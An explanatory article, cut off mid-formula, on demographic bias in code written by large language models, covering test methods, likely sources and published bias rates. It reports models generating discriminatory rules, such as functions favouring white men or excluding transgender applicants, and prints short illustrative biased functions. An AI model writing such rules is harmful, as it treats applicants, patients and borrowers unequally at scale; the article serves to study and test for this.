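# Demographic bias in code written by large language models, and how deployers should test for it

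## What bias in generated code means

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write functions, database queries and longer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Some of this code helps organisations decide who gets a job interview, a loan or medical treatment, and it can treat people differently by sex, race, age or income. *Code bias* means that a program's logic treats demographic groups differently without justification.

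An early case drew wide attention in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's release. Steven Piantadosi, who headed a computation and language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the chatbot for a Python function to check whether someone would be a good scientist. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) quotes his prompt, which asked for the check to be based on "a JSON description of their race and gender". According to the news site The Story Exchange, the resulting code approved only white men. *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022) reported that it approved white or Asian men. The two accounts may describe different runs, since the same prompt can produce different code each time. Piantadosi wrote on Twitter that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had "not come close to addressing the problem of bias" (spiantado,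 2022).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that users give such answers a "thumbs down". Piantadosi told Alba that this put the burden on users, when the system's architecture, training data and goals needed attention. OpenAI soon changed the chatbot's reply to this prompt. When Borji gave the 30 January 2023 version the same prompt, the reply was that race and gender have no bearing on whether someone would be a good scientist.

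The example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The prompt supplied only race and gender, so any function that used its inputs had to discriminate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which reports OpenAI's tests of its early code-writing model Codex, had already described such prompts as often "leading in their own right". A model that adds a discriminatory rule unasked is more worrying. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Rabbi, Ling and colleagues asked models in neutral terms to complete a function that decides whether a person is suitable to be a journalist. The person's record included their university subject and communication skills, along with their gender and religion. In one example of the output, the function required a journalism degree and also excluded anyone transgender.

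### How a biased rule differs from a biased sentence

A language model produces code the same way it produces prose. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates from the prompt how probable each possible next token is. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the program is complete. After `if gender ==`, for instance, the probabilities depend on what followed similar lines in the training data and on any later training the developer used to discourage certain answers. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a rule is fair, and the standard tests of generated code do not check it either. Rabbi and colleagues point out that HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of programming problems, measure only whether the code works.

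Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare a biased sentence with a biased function in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*. A chatbot asked about poverty might answer "People whose age is under 18", when the factual answer depends on income (they give a US figure of $13,850). When they asked ChatGPT models for a function to analyse a person's poverty status, the code used only age to determine it.

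A reader can see the mistake in a biased sentence and dispute it. A biased function sits inside a larger system and returns true or false for each record, so the people it turns down see the decision but not the code behind it. It applies the same rule to ten applicants or ten million, and programmers also copy functions from one system into another. For these reasons, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warns that biased code can do harm "at scale", either by withholding an opportunity or resource from a group or by reinforcing its subordination. Code is easier to test than prose, though, because anyone who has the function can run it on as many invented people as they like and see exactly what it does.

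### Definitions and two kinds of test

A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race, age or religion, that should not affect the decision at hand; many papers call it a sensitive attribute. A *proxy* is a variable that is not itself protected but correlates with a protected attribute, as postcode often does with race. Let f be a program, x everything in a person's record except one protected attribute, and a and b two values of that attribute. The program treats the attribute as irrelevant if

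f(x, a) = f(x, b)

for every x and every pair of values a and b. Huang and colleagues and Rabbi and colleagues both count a program as biased when it breaks this condition. The following eligibility function, which takes an annual income and a sex, breaks it in four lines:

```python
def eligible(income, sex):
    if sex == "female":
        return income >= 30000
    return income >= 25000
```

A woman with an income of 27,000 fails and a man with the same income passes. A *counterfactual test* runs the function on a pair like this, two records that differ only in one protected attribute, and checks whether the output changes. The outputs differ only when the income is at least 25,000 but less than 30,000. At 40,000 both people pass and at 20,000 both fail, so a tester who tried only those incomes would miss the difference.

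A *group comparison* runs the code on realistic data and compares outcomes or error rates between demographic groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and in each group 40 people earn less than 25,000, 20 earn between 25,000 and 30,000, and 40 earn more. The function approves 40 women and 60 men. The share of a group that receives the favourable outcome is its *selection rate*, here 40% for women and 60% for men. The four-fifths rule in US employment practice compares these rates. The counterfactual test instead measures the share of applicants whose result changes when the tester flips their recorded sex. Here, the result changes for the 20 women and 20 men in the middle band, or 20% of all 200 applicants. *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (2022) calls this fraction the causal discrimination score.

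The two tests can also give conflicting results about whether a problem exists. Suppose a programmer deletes `sex` from the function and instead requires five years of work without a break. A counterfactual test on sex now finds no difference, because the function no longer reads sex. But if more women than men have taken time out to care for children, a group comparison will still show a lower selection rate for women. Conversely, where women earn less than men, a lower income threshold for women could equalise the two selection rates. A group comparison would then show no gap, although the function treats a man and a woman with the same income differently. A deployer, meaning an organisation that puts generated code into use, can therefore miss a problem by running only one of the tests.

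Despite the similar name, *counterfactual fairness* is a more demanding idea than the counterfactual test. *Fairness Testing* (Chen et al., 2022) explains that it concerns what would have happened had the person belonged to another group, so the features that the protected attribute influences must change too. In the example, a tester would have to change the woman's work history along with her sex. That can expose a proxy, but it requires a causal model of how sex affects work history, and people may reasonably dispute the model. Changing the attribute alone, which Chen et al. call causal fairness, needs no such model. Huang and colleagues and Rabbi and colleagues use this simpler version in their studies of generated code.

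### When a protected attribute belongs in the rule

A protected attribute in the code, or an output that changes with it, is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove bias. A function that pays a state pension from a certain age fails a counterfactual test on age because eligibility is meant to depend on age. A dosing function may properly recommend a lower starting dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, who clear the drug more slowly. Other programs read sex or race to report selection rates by group, which organisations use to look for bias.

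Rabbi and colleagues define social bias in code as "unjustified disparities" caused by an attribute that should not logically affect the outcome of the task. Their benchmark lists the attributes that a decision may use in each category of task, and for licences the list includes age. The formal definition in Huang and colleagues makes no exception for justified differences. A function is biased for a protected attribute if its output changes with that attribute. The researchers judge what is legitimate earlier, when they decide which attributes to call protected.

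That decision can be contentious. Huang and colleagues treat education and occupation as protected attributes, along with race and gender. They judged a GPT-4 function for assessing employability to be biased because it considered education and because it favoured candidates aged 30 to 50. The age rule is hard to defend, but many employers would say that a hiring rule should consider education. Rabbi and colleagues also include education among their seven demographic dimensions, but they list it as a relevant attribute for tasks about occupations. So a study's Code Bias Score, the share of generated programs that its test labels biased, depends partly on which attributes the researchers chose to protect, and another team could choose differently.

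One way to make the judgement explicit is to sort the inputs before anyone writes code. Rabbi and colleagues do this with an automated system that reads the task description and marks each attribute as required or restricted. Attributes the task does not call for are restricted by default. This default is sensible, but it relies on the description. If a manager asks for a function that shortlists people under 35, the task requires age, but using it is still unjustified. It helps to ask whether the attribute itself matters to the decision or merely stands in for something the organisation could measure directly. Age itself matters for an age-based pension because it determines who is entitled. In a rule for firefighters, age would probably stand in for fitness, which a fitness test would measure better. A justification also covers only the particular use of an attribute. There may be good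 reason for a dosing function to use sex, but it could still apply the wrong adjustment to women.

### Three problems under one name

The first problem is a rule that names a demographic group. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) illustrates this with a function that appoints team leads by selecting every candidate whose gender is male. The paper's unbiased version selects candidates with a leadership score of 90 or more. A reviewer can find the fault by reading the biased function, and a counterfactual test will confirm it.

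Code can also disadvantage a group without mentioning it. If the leadership score comes from managers who rate men more generously, the "unbiased" function will keep appointing too many men, and a reader won't be able to tell why from the code. A database query that leaves out people with a missing field has the same problem if the field is missing more often for recent immigrants. So can a machine-learning pipeline, which is code that selects input columns, prepares data and trains a predictive model. If the pipeline drops the race column but keeps postcode, the model may recover much of what the programmer removed. Basha and colleagues distinguish *proxy bias*, where a variable stands in for a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. Their final labels for individual pieces of code include proxy bias but not disparate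 impact, and they removed categories that a reader could not reliably infer from one static snippet. To find disparate impact, a deployer needs to compare groups using data about the people the program will affect.

A different problem arises when the quality of the code varies with the user. Suppose two people ask for the same payroll program, one in standard English and the other in a regional dialect, and the second gets a program with more errors. Both programs could pass every counterfactual test on employee records, since neither has to contain a rule about anyone's sex, race or origin. The unequal treatment happened when the model wrote the programs, so the tester has to vary the request, changing only the information about who is asking or who will use the program, and compare how well the resulting programs work.

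### Reviewed code and code generated on demand

How a deployer can check for any of these problems depends on when the code is written. In conventional development, a programmer asks a model for a function, reads it, tests it and releases it. The function then stays fixed until someone edits it, so a test result remains informative as long as the code and the population change little. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* assumes this arrangement when it recommends that users treat generated code as untrusted until they have reviewed it. Basha and colleagues also treat bias as a problem for the developers who decide whether to accept a model's suggestion.

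Other systems generate new code for each request. For example, a manager types a question about staff into an analytics tool, a model writes a database query, and the tool runs it and shows the manager a list of names. Perhaps nobody reads the query. The next manager to ask the same question may get a different query, so a deployer who tests the first learns little about the second.

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, 334 tasks concerned with income, employability and health insurance. On a single run, the code for 52.10% of the tasks was biased by age under their definition. When they ran each task five times, 84.13% of the tasks produced age-biased code at least once. If every task had carried the same independent 52.10% chance of bias on each run, that figure would have been about 97%, which suggests that the model was more prone to bias on some tasks than on others.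 For roughly a third of the tasks, a single run would have shown code without age bias, but at least one of five runs would have shown bias. A programmer who reviews one output and releases it needs only that version to be unbiased, but an organisation that lets the model write new code for every request has to expect biased versions too, and has to test the system that generates the code over repeated runs.

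Code generated on demand can also change even if the deployer changes nothing. ChatGPT's answer to the question about good scientists changed within weeks because OpenAI had altered the chatbot. That change was an improvement, but an organisation using a hosted model cannot be sure the next one will be, and the model it tested may no longer be in service.

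## How patterns in training data reach generated code

A language model's parameters are the numbers that determine which token it is likely to write next. Developers set them by training the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and public code. If that collection mentions nurses alongside women more often than alongside men, the word "nurse" raises the probability of "she" or "female". This association affects a program only when the requested code can express it, for instance in a function that takes `gender` as an input. The model may then complete the function with a line that selects women.

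*Mitigating Gender Bias in Code Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Qin, Wang et al., 2024) gives an example from CodeGen-2B, a small code-writing model made by Salesforce. The prompt contained two complete functions followed by the header `find_outstanding_nurses(nurses, gender)`. The model assigned a probability of 73.32% to favouring women and 1.19% to favouring men. Nothing in the header links either gender to being outstanding, so the preference must have come from the model's parameters.

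Establishing how a biased rule got into generated code is much harder than showing that it is there. Researchers could use training-data attribution, which estimates the training documents that most influenced an output. They could also train a second model without the suspect documents and compare the two. No published study appears to have done either for such a rule. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, leave the causal mechanisms to future work. The available evidence comes mostly from tests of finished models and is better for some routes than for others.

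### Stereotypes in prose

OpenAI's 2021 tests of Codex come closest to locating a source. OpenAI made Codex by further training a GPT language model on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The researchers prompted Codex and the general-purpose model GPT-3 to write about particular genders, races and religions, and counted the words that appeared nearby. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that Codex's code comments (notes for human readers) had similar biases to GPT-3's text but less variety. Both models used "terrorist" and "violent" more often with Islam than with other groups.

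The researchers then ran the same count on the comments in the GitHub training data. Negative, profane and job-related words were no more common near the names of groups than elsewhere. The association therefore probably came from the prose that the underlying model was trained on before the code. This is moderate evidence that stereotypes carry over from prose to comments. It is weaker evidence about program logic, because the count did not cover logic and the prompts explicitly asked about the groups.

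Codex also wrote assumptions about people into its code. Given only `def race(x):`, it often produced a short list of mutually exclusive categories, in several cases only "white", "black" and "none". The paper attributes this partly to social bias in the training data and partly to existing programs for datasets that already sort people this way. These were unfiltered research models, so a commercial product might have behaved differently even then.

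Qin and colleagues tried to change an association inside the model. They measured it by comparing the model's pronouns with the real make-up of 320 professions:

score = |P(he) − f(he)| + |P(she) − f(she)|

Here P is the probability the model gives to each pronoun, and f is the share of men or women in the profession. In the paper, f is 0.45 for male nurses and 0.55 for female nurses. If the two nurse probabilities above were for "he" and "she", the score would be 0.44 + 0.18 = 0.62. A score of zero means the model matches the job market, not that it treats men and women equally. For example, a function that chooses the best nurses by sex is unjustified even if it picks women 55% of the time.

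The researchers found 189 rows of one weight matrix in CodeGen-2B that seemed most closely tied to gender, and retrained only those. On prompts they had not used for the editing, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.37, and the model still solved about 21% of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt. When they retrained every parameter, the score fell to 0.21, but the model solved only 3% of the problems. So in this small model, the gender association could be at least partly separated from the ability to write code. An older editing method, which overwrites a stored fact, overcorrected. After that edit, CodeLlama-7B assigned a 98.7% probability to favouring women when asked to find "better" senators.

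### Tutorial code

Some biased code may have a more ordinary source. People learning to build predictive models practise on a handful of free datasets. Adult Income, taken from the 1994 US census, asks them to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit asks which of 1,000 borrowers are a credit risk. Both datasets record sex, and Adult Income also records race. An exercise might simply remove the answer and train a classifier on everything else:

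```python
X = data.drop(columns=["income"])
y = data["income"]
classifier.fit(X, y)
```

This code uses sex and race without naming either. The hypothesis is that language models were trained on so many programs like it that they reproduce the pattern when someone asks for a real lending or hiring model.

Published code for these datasets is plentiful. For *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* (2020), Biswas and Rajan collected 302 notebooks for Adult Income and 65 for German Credit from Kaggle, a data-science site. A notebook is a document that combines code with its output and commentary. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2022) describes 33 Kaggle models for Adult Income and 17 for German Credit that had a protected attribute in their training data. The study selected only models that met this condition,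 so the counts do not show how common the practice is.

Language models have also been exposed to the datasets. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the first rows of the tested datasets that were public before 2021, including Adult Income. It found no sign that they had memorised random rows of Adult Income. This pattern would be expected if the models knew the dataset mainly from notebooks, which often show the first rows of a table. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B could not reproduce the exact column names but identified the dataset and described its uses. Neither finding shows that this exposure causes biased code.

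Models select among columns rather than passing all of them to the classifier, so the simplest version of the hypothesis is wrong. Bui and colleagues added three useless columns (an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number) to each of seven datasets and told the models to use only useful attributes. Llama 3.3 70B included 89.1% of the protected attributes but only 11.0% of the useless ones. Tutorials may still have taught models to treat age, sex and race as normal inputs, but a model that had learned from prose that these attributes predict income or crime would probably make the same selection.

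In the same study, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B made no statistically significant use of race when it wrote if-statements to predict income, but 94% of the machine-learning pipelines it wrote for the same task used race. Tutorials in the training data could explain the difference, because they consist largely of pipelines. Later training that discourages open discrimination could also explain it, since a pipeline only lists race as a column and the classifier's training determines how it is used. The tutorial explanation remains a hypothesis until someone trains comparable models with and without the tutorial notebooks.

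### Examples and inputs in the prompt

The evidence is strongest for imitation of the prompt, because researchers can change the prompt while keeping the model the same. In *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to complete function headers such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. They preceded the header with complete functions on harmless subjects, such as one that selects red apples above a certain size. InCoder-6B, a model from Facebook, wrote code that selected people whose ethnicity was "Hispanic".

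Liu and colleagues then varied the number of example functions in the prompt. With no examples, they found no biased programs from either InCoder or CodeGen. For InCoder, the share of biased programs was 8.53% with one example, 31.55% with two and 40.01% with three. For CodeGen, it was 14.05%, 39.30% and 52.63%. When both functions in a two-example prompt concerned people, the share was 55.75% for InCoder and 63.42% for CodeGen.

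A function about apples contains no information about ethnicity, but it gives the model a pattern for comparing an attribute with a fixed value. The model then fills in the value from what it learned in training. The zero for prompts without examples does not show that the models were otherwise fair, because they may have failed to write a usable filter. Liu and colleagues found that these models needed at least two complete example functions to perform the task properly.

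*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* predicted that a model would continue biased code with more biased code, because models tend to match the quality of their prompts. It based this prediction on an experiment with bugs. Researchers put three solved problems before each new task, and Codex wrote worse code when those solutions contained subtle errors than when they were correct. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. A discriminatory function elsewhere in a file seems likely to have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test that.

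A prompt's instructions about which inputs to use can also affect bias. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for functions to assess credit risk from the German Credit attributes. They counted a function as biased if changing one attribute altered the result for more than 10% of the people in the dataset. When the prompt required the model to use every attribute, 62% of the functions were biased by sex, compared with 21% when the model could choose, so the higher figure reflects the instruction as much as it reflects GPT-4o.

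Letting the model choose attributes does not always reduce bias. For COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, 7% of GPT-4o's functions were biased by race when it chose from the list, but 80% were when the prompt first asked which attributes the task needed and then showed the list. A low bias rate under one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the association.

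Even the order of the list can affect bias. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, moved the protected attributes from the front of the list to the back. The share of biased programs from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 50.4% to 43.7%, while for Qwen3-8B it rose slightly, from 66.3% to 68.4%.

### Later training and the direction of preference

After initial training, developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its replies. This can discourage some kinds of output or reverse a preference the model learned earlier. *FairCode* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both in functions that score candidates and patients. Many of the 11 models tested often left race out. Where the code used gender in hiring and university admissions, it tended to favour women, and in medical tasks the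 code from most models favoured women and Black patients. Bias was more obvious for age in hiring, and for parents' income and education in admissions.

Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast. They gave GPT-4o the attributes in Adult Income and let it choose which to use to predict income. Of the resulting functions, 99% were biased by age and 78% by sex, but none by race. Gemini's figures were 100%, 84% and zero. Race is in the dataset alongside sex, so a model that simply copied the columns would be expected to treat them alike. Training that covers race more thoroughly than age would explain the pattern.

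The evidence for this route is still indirect. Text about diversity programmes or unequal access to health care could also produce a preference for women or Black patients without any later training. A proper test would give a model the same coding tasks before and after its later training, but Du and colleagues used only the instruction-tuned versions of the open models.

Rabbi and colleagues found that the preferred group also depends on the model. They gave four models the same neutrally worded tasks and recorded which racial group the biased programs favoured. GPT-3.5-turbo leaned towards Black people, Google's codechat-bison towards white people and CodeLlama-70B towards Asian people, while Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards both Hispanic and Asian people. Neither the wording of the tasks nor a single stereotype that every model absorbed from society can explain the difference. Rabbi and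 colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training data and later training, but they did not test either explanation.

Some of these preferences are based on few programs. Only 4.31% of the 1,715 programs Claude 3 Haiku wrote, or roughly 70, were biased by race. These programs favoured particular groups more strongly than the other models' programs did, so a low bias rate did not mean a weak preference. If a deployer replaces one model with another, the overall score may be similar even though the new model's code favours different people.

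### Whether larger models are more biased

Liu and colleagues found that bias increased with model size. Codex, the largest model they tested, had the highest rate, at 82.64%. Later comparisons do not show a steady trend. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters and M for millions.

| Model family | What the study measured | Result by size | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | Share of programs labelled biased | 1.3B: 23.52%; 6.7B: 32.55% | Liu and colleagues |
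| CodeGen | Share of programs labelled biased | 350M: 9.36%; 2.7B: 45.15%; 6.1B: 62.65% | Liu and colleagues |
| CodeLlama | Distance from real gender split in jobs | 7B: 0.74; 13B: 0.61; 34B: 0.68 | Qin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 | Use of protected attributes | Highest at 1.5B, lowest at 14B, tested up to 72B | Bui and colleagues |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | Share of programs with a biased scoring rule | 8B: 60%; 14B: 71%; 32B: 56% | Sun and colleagues |

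Liu and colleagues may have found more bias in larger CodeGen models partly because those models are better at completing code. The researchers labelled a program biased if it named a demographic group. CodeGen sometimes wrote `person[ethnicity] == 'ethnicity'`, which is useless but names no group, so they counted it as acceptable. A model that completes the pattern more reliably will name a group more often. The largest CodeGen model solved 26% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, twice the smallest model's share.

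The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of models. The 350M version of CodeGen had the lowest bias rate in Liu and colleagues' study but the worst score, 0.98, of the eight models in Qin and colleagues'. On Qin and colleagues' measure, a model that almost never writes "he" or "she" scores close to 1, because it is far from the real split for both. The 350M model's score may reflect only that it rarely writes either word.

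Among commercial models, Huang and colleagues found more age bias in GPT-4 than in the earlier GPT-3.5-turbo. None of these comparisons includes a leading model from late 2026, and they give deployers no reason to assume that either larger or smaller models will be fairer.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 1.0, the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

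Suppose a model can complete a function with one biased line, which has a probability of 30%, or with any of seven unbiased lines at 10% each. At a temperature of 1.0, the model writes the biased line 30% of the time. At 0.2, it does so about 97% of the time, because the biased line is the most likely single option. If the most likely line were unbiased, lowering the temperature would reduce the bias.

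When Rabbi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of biased programs rose from 28.5% to 65.2% for CodeLlama-70B and from 60.6% to 69.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but fell from 40.1% to 19.4% for Codechat-bison. Claude 3 Haiku's share peaked at 44.4% at a temperature of 0.8 and was 38.6% at 0.2.

Other models have shown smaller effects. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from about 51% at temperature zero to 43% at temperature 1.0, while Qwen3-8B's stayed between 62% and 64%. Liu and colleagues found that bias in CodeGen-6B was high at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5 and fell above 0.6.

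A model's weights determine how probable each line of code is, but the temperature affects how often the model writes it. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that bias is a property of the weights and not an artefact of sampling. Their own results make this distinction less clear, because CodeLlama's bias rate more than doubled when the temperature changed and the weights did not. A rate measured at one temperature may therefore be a poor guide to a tool that runs at another.

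## How often models write rules that use protected attributes

Published rates of code bias range from zero to 100%. Much of this spread comes from what researchers asked the models to write and how they decided which programs were biased. Most studies report a Code Bias Score. If a model writes N programs and a test labels B of them biased, then

CBS = 100 × B / N

Huang and colleagues include every program in N, while Rabbi and colleagues include only those that run. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 20 crash and 24 of the other 80 are biased. The score is 24% by the first method and 30% by the second. Rabbi and colleagues report that more than 95% of their programs ran, so the choice made little difference to their results.

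An overall bias score covers several attributes and usually counts a program once if it is biased by any of them. Adding attributes can therefore raise the score but can't lower it, which makes two overall scores hard to compare unless they cover the same attributes.

### Prompts designed to provoke bias

The first measurements used prompts that strongly encouraged discrimination. Liu and colleagues combined adjectives such as "disgusting" and "lazy" with eight attributes, including ethnicity, religion and occupation, to make 392 function headers. Each model completed each header ten times, for a total of 3,920 programs per model. People labelled programs from InCoder and CodeGen as biased or not, and the researchers used most of these labels to train a classifier based on BERT, an older language model. The classifier then assessed programs from all the models, labelling a program biased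 if its estimated probability of bias was 50% or more.

Codex's overall score of 82.64% hardly depended on the adjective. It was 80.22% for one set of negative words and 82.38% for positive words such as "superb" and "stylish", so an insult in the function's name can't explain the result. Each function header described a kind of person and included a demographic attribute to select by, so the obvious way to complete it was to name a group. The score mostly measures how readily Codex completed such requests, and is only weak evidence of how it would have handled neutral ones.

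These results are now mainly of historical interest. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FairCoder* that newer models usually reject such prompts. Huang and colleagues add that programmers rarely write functions like these and that the functions make no important decisions.

### Ordinary requests with a list of attributes

Huang and colleagues looked for bias in more plausible tasks. They had GPT-4 propose 1,000 tasks for each of three public datasets, which covered adult income, employees and health insurance. They then removed near-duplicates, tasks that invited bias (such as predicting creditworthiness from gender) and tasks with little bearing on people's lives. This left 334 tasks (93 on income, 134 on employment and 107 on insurance). Each prompt asked for a function and listed attributes that the model "may choose to use".

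The testing tool first converts each program into a syntax tree, which breaks the code into parts such as parameters and comparisons. From the tree, it collects the values that the code compares with each parameter, then adds values from other generated programs. It runs the function on every combination of these values, changing one protected attribute at a time. For example, three ages and two sexes give six age comparisons (three pairs of ages for each sex) and three sex comparisons (one at each age). Two people examined the programs that would not run, and a third settled any disagreement.

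The five models dated from 2023 or earlier. The share of programs biased by gender ranged from 13.47% for Google's PaLM-2-CodeChat-bison to 49.10% for Anthropic's Claude-instant-1. For age, it ranged from 11.98% for the Google model to 52.10% for GPT-4-turbo. The Google model's low bias rates partly reflect poor code. Its functions did what the prompt asked in only 33.23% of cases, compared with 63.17% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and a useless function that returns the same answer for everyone still passes a counterfactual test.

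The scores for race were much lower, between 0.90% and 2.99%, but they may understate how often models use race when it is available. The paper lists race as an attribute only for the income dataset. If the prompts followed that list, only 93 of the 334 tasks included race, yet the scores are percentages of all 334. GPT-4-turbo's seven race-biased programs would then be 7.5% of the programs for tasks that included race, instead of 2.10% of all programs.

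To check their tool, the researchers read the programs from the Google model and labelled them by hand. All 141 cases of bias the tool found were real, but it missed another 12. One reason was that its list of ages stopped at 65, so it could not detect a rule that treated people over 65 differently. When the researchers added values from US census data, the tool found all 12, but its running time rose from 57 seconds to 3,959 seconds. They left the extra values out of the standard version.

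The wording of the prompt also affected the score. Across five versions with nearly the same meaning, GPT-3.5-turbo's gender score varied from 25.68% to 44.71%. This 19-point range is larger than the 16-point difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in the main experiment. A small difference between two models on one prompt is therefore a weak reason to choose one over the other.

### Repeated runs

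Huang and colleagues use two further scores to describe how bias varies from run to run. Each covers K runs of the same set of tasks:

CBS_U@K = 100 × (tasks with at least one biased program) / (all tasks)

CBS_I@K = 100 × (tasks with K biased programs) / (all tasks)

The letters stand for union and intersection. As K grows, the union score never falls and the intersection score never rises, so neither means much unless the number of runs is stated.

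The rise in GPT-4-turbo's age bias described earlier, from 52.10% on one run to 84.13% over five, is the difference between its CBS and its CBS_U@5. Its CBS_I@5 was 18.26%. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of bias for every task, the two five-run scores would have been

CBS_U@5 = 100 × (1 − 0.479⁵) ≈ 97.5%

CBS_I@5 = 100 × 0.521⁵ ≈ 3.8%

Bias clusters by prompt. Of the 334 tasks, 53 never produced biased code and 61 always did. If every task had been equally likely to produce biased code, about 8 would never have done so and about 13 always would have.

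A simple mixture of tasks comes close to all three scores. If 16% of tasks always produced age-biased code, 14% never did, and the other 70% did so half the time, the expected scores would be 51% on one run, 84% for the union over five runs and 18% for the intersection. Other mixtures would also fit, but they must all include tasks with very different risks of producing age-biased code.

The clustering was stronger for PaLM-2-CodeChat-bison. It wrote age-biased code for 40 tasks in a single run and for 86 tasks in at least one of five runs. If the runs had been independent, the second figure would have been about 158. For 20 tasks, the code was biased in all five runs.

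An average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often a model writes biased code for the one task an organisation cares about. Even five runs of that task may not be enough to reveal bias. If a prompt leads to biased code 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five runs will be unbiased.

### Records that contain protected attributes

*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Solar, a tool that generates coding prompts and tests for the resulting code. Rabbi and colleagues later used Solar with SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 tasks about social benefits, university admissions and awards, employee development, health programmes, licences, hobbies and occupations. The researchers wrote some tasks by hand and had GPT-4o produce more, which they corrected and cross-checked.

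The journalist task described earlier is typical. The prompt gives the model a neutral description and a `Person` record that mixes relevant and protected attributes. The function's only parameter is the person, so its header doesn't point the model towards `gender` or `race`, whereas Liu and colleagues' headers did.

Solar then runs a counterfactual test on each protected attribute. The record's definition lists each attribute's possible values, so Solar doesn't have to infer them from the generated code. Each model wrote five programs per task, or 1,715 in total, at a temperature of 1.0.

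The table compares the results with those of Huang and colleagues. Every figure is a percentage of programs. The last column covers programs biased by any attribute in the study, including attributes not shown here.

| Study | Model | Age | Gender | Race | Education | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | PaLM-2-CodeChat-bison | 11.98 | 13.47 | 0.90 | 8.68 | 19.46 |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude-instant-1 | 34.13 | 49.10 | 1.80 | 31.44 | 61.38 |
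| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 23.95 | 23.35 | 1.80 | 24.85 | 43.41 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | 52.10 | 34.13 | 2.10 | 32.63 | 76.65 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 39.52 | 38.92 | 2.99 | 30.54 | 60.78 |
| Rabbi and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 31.25 | 20.93 | 19.42 | 34.64 | 60.58 |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Codechat-bison | 21.81 | 14.69 | 10.44 | 11.55 | 40.06 |
| Rabbi and colleagues | CodeLlama-70B | 10.50 | 10.90 | 7.81 | 13.94 | 28.34 |
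| Rabbi and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | 14.69 | 5.25 | 4.31 | 17.84 | 36.33 |

GPT-3.5-turbo appears in both studies, though perhaps in different versions. Its gender scores are close, at 23.35% and 20.93%, but its race scores are 1.80% and 19.42%. Fewer of Huang and colleagues' tasks offered race, which could explain part of the gap. But even if only 93 did, counting only those tasks would raise the 1.80% to just about 6%. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the tasks or in how the studies presented the attributes.

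Many of the biased programs showed bias on several attributes. On SocialBias-Bench, 60.58% of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs were biased by at least one of the seven attributes, and its scores for the individual attributes add up to 173%. The average biased program was thus biased by nearly three attributes.

Rabbi and colleagues also measured Pass@attribute, the share of choices about attributes that the programs got right. Using a relevant attribute is correct, and so is leaving out a protected one. GPT-3.5-turbo had the lowest score, at 66.60%, and codechat-bison the highest, at 79.60%. The researchers suggest that models which rely on protected attributes also tend to neglect relevant ones. The figures are weak evidence for this, because using a protected attribute lowers a model's score even if it uses every relevant attribute correctly.

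### Functions that award points

*FairCoder*, titled *FairCode* in an earlier version, tests functions that score people rather than accept or reject them. The model first sees an unbiased example that adds points for qualities such as problem-solving skill. It then has to write a similar function for another purpose, from a description that lists protected and relevant attributes in random order. The latest version has 955 function-writing prompts, covering 540 occupations, 320 university subjects and 95 medical treatments. Du and colleagues collected ten responses to each prompt from 11 models.

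The study's detector searches the text of the code, without running it, for a condition that names a protected attribute, then extracts how many points the next line adds or subtracts. On 200 programs, its results matched human labels 96% of the time. GPT-4o matched the same labels only 68% of the time, which is a reason for caution about using a language model as the judge.

Du and colleagues report three measures. The *refusal rate*, R, is the share of responses that leave out the protected attribute. The name is misleading, since a model can "refuse" in this sense and still write a perfectly good function. *Preference entropy*, E, measures how evenly the code distributes points among groups when it does use the attribute:

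E = −Σ p(g) log p(g) / log n

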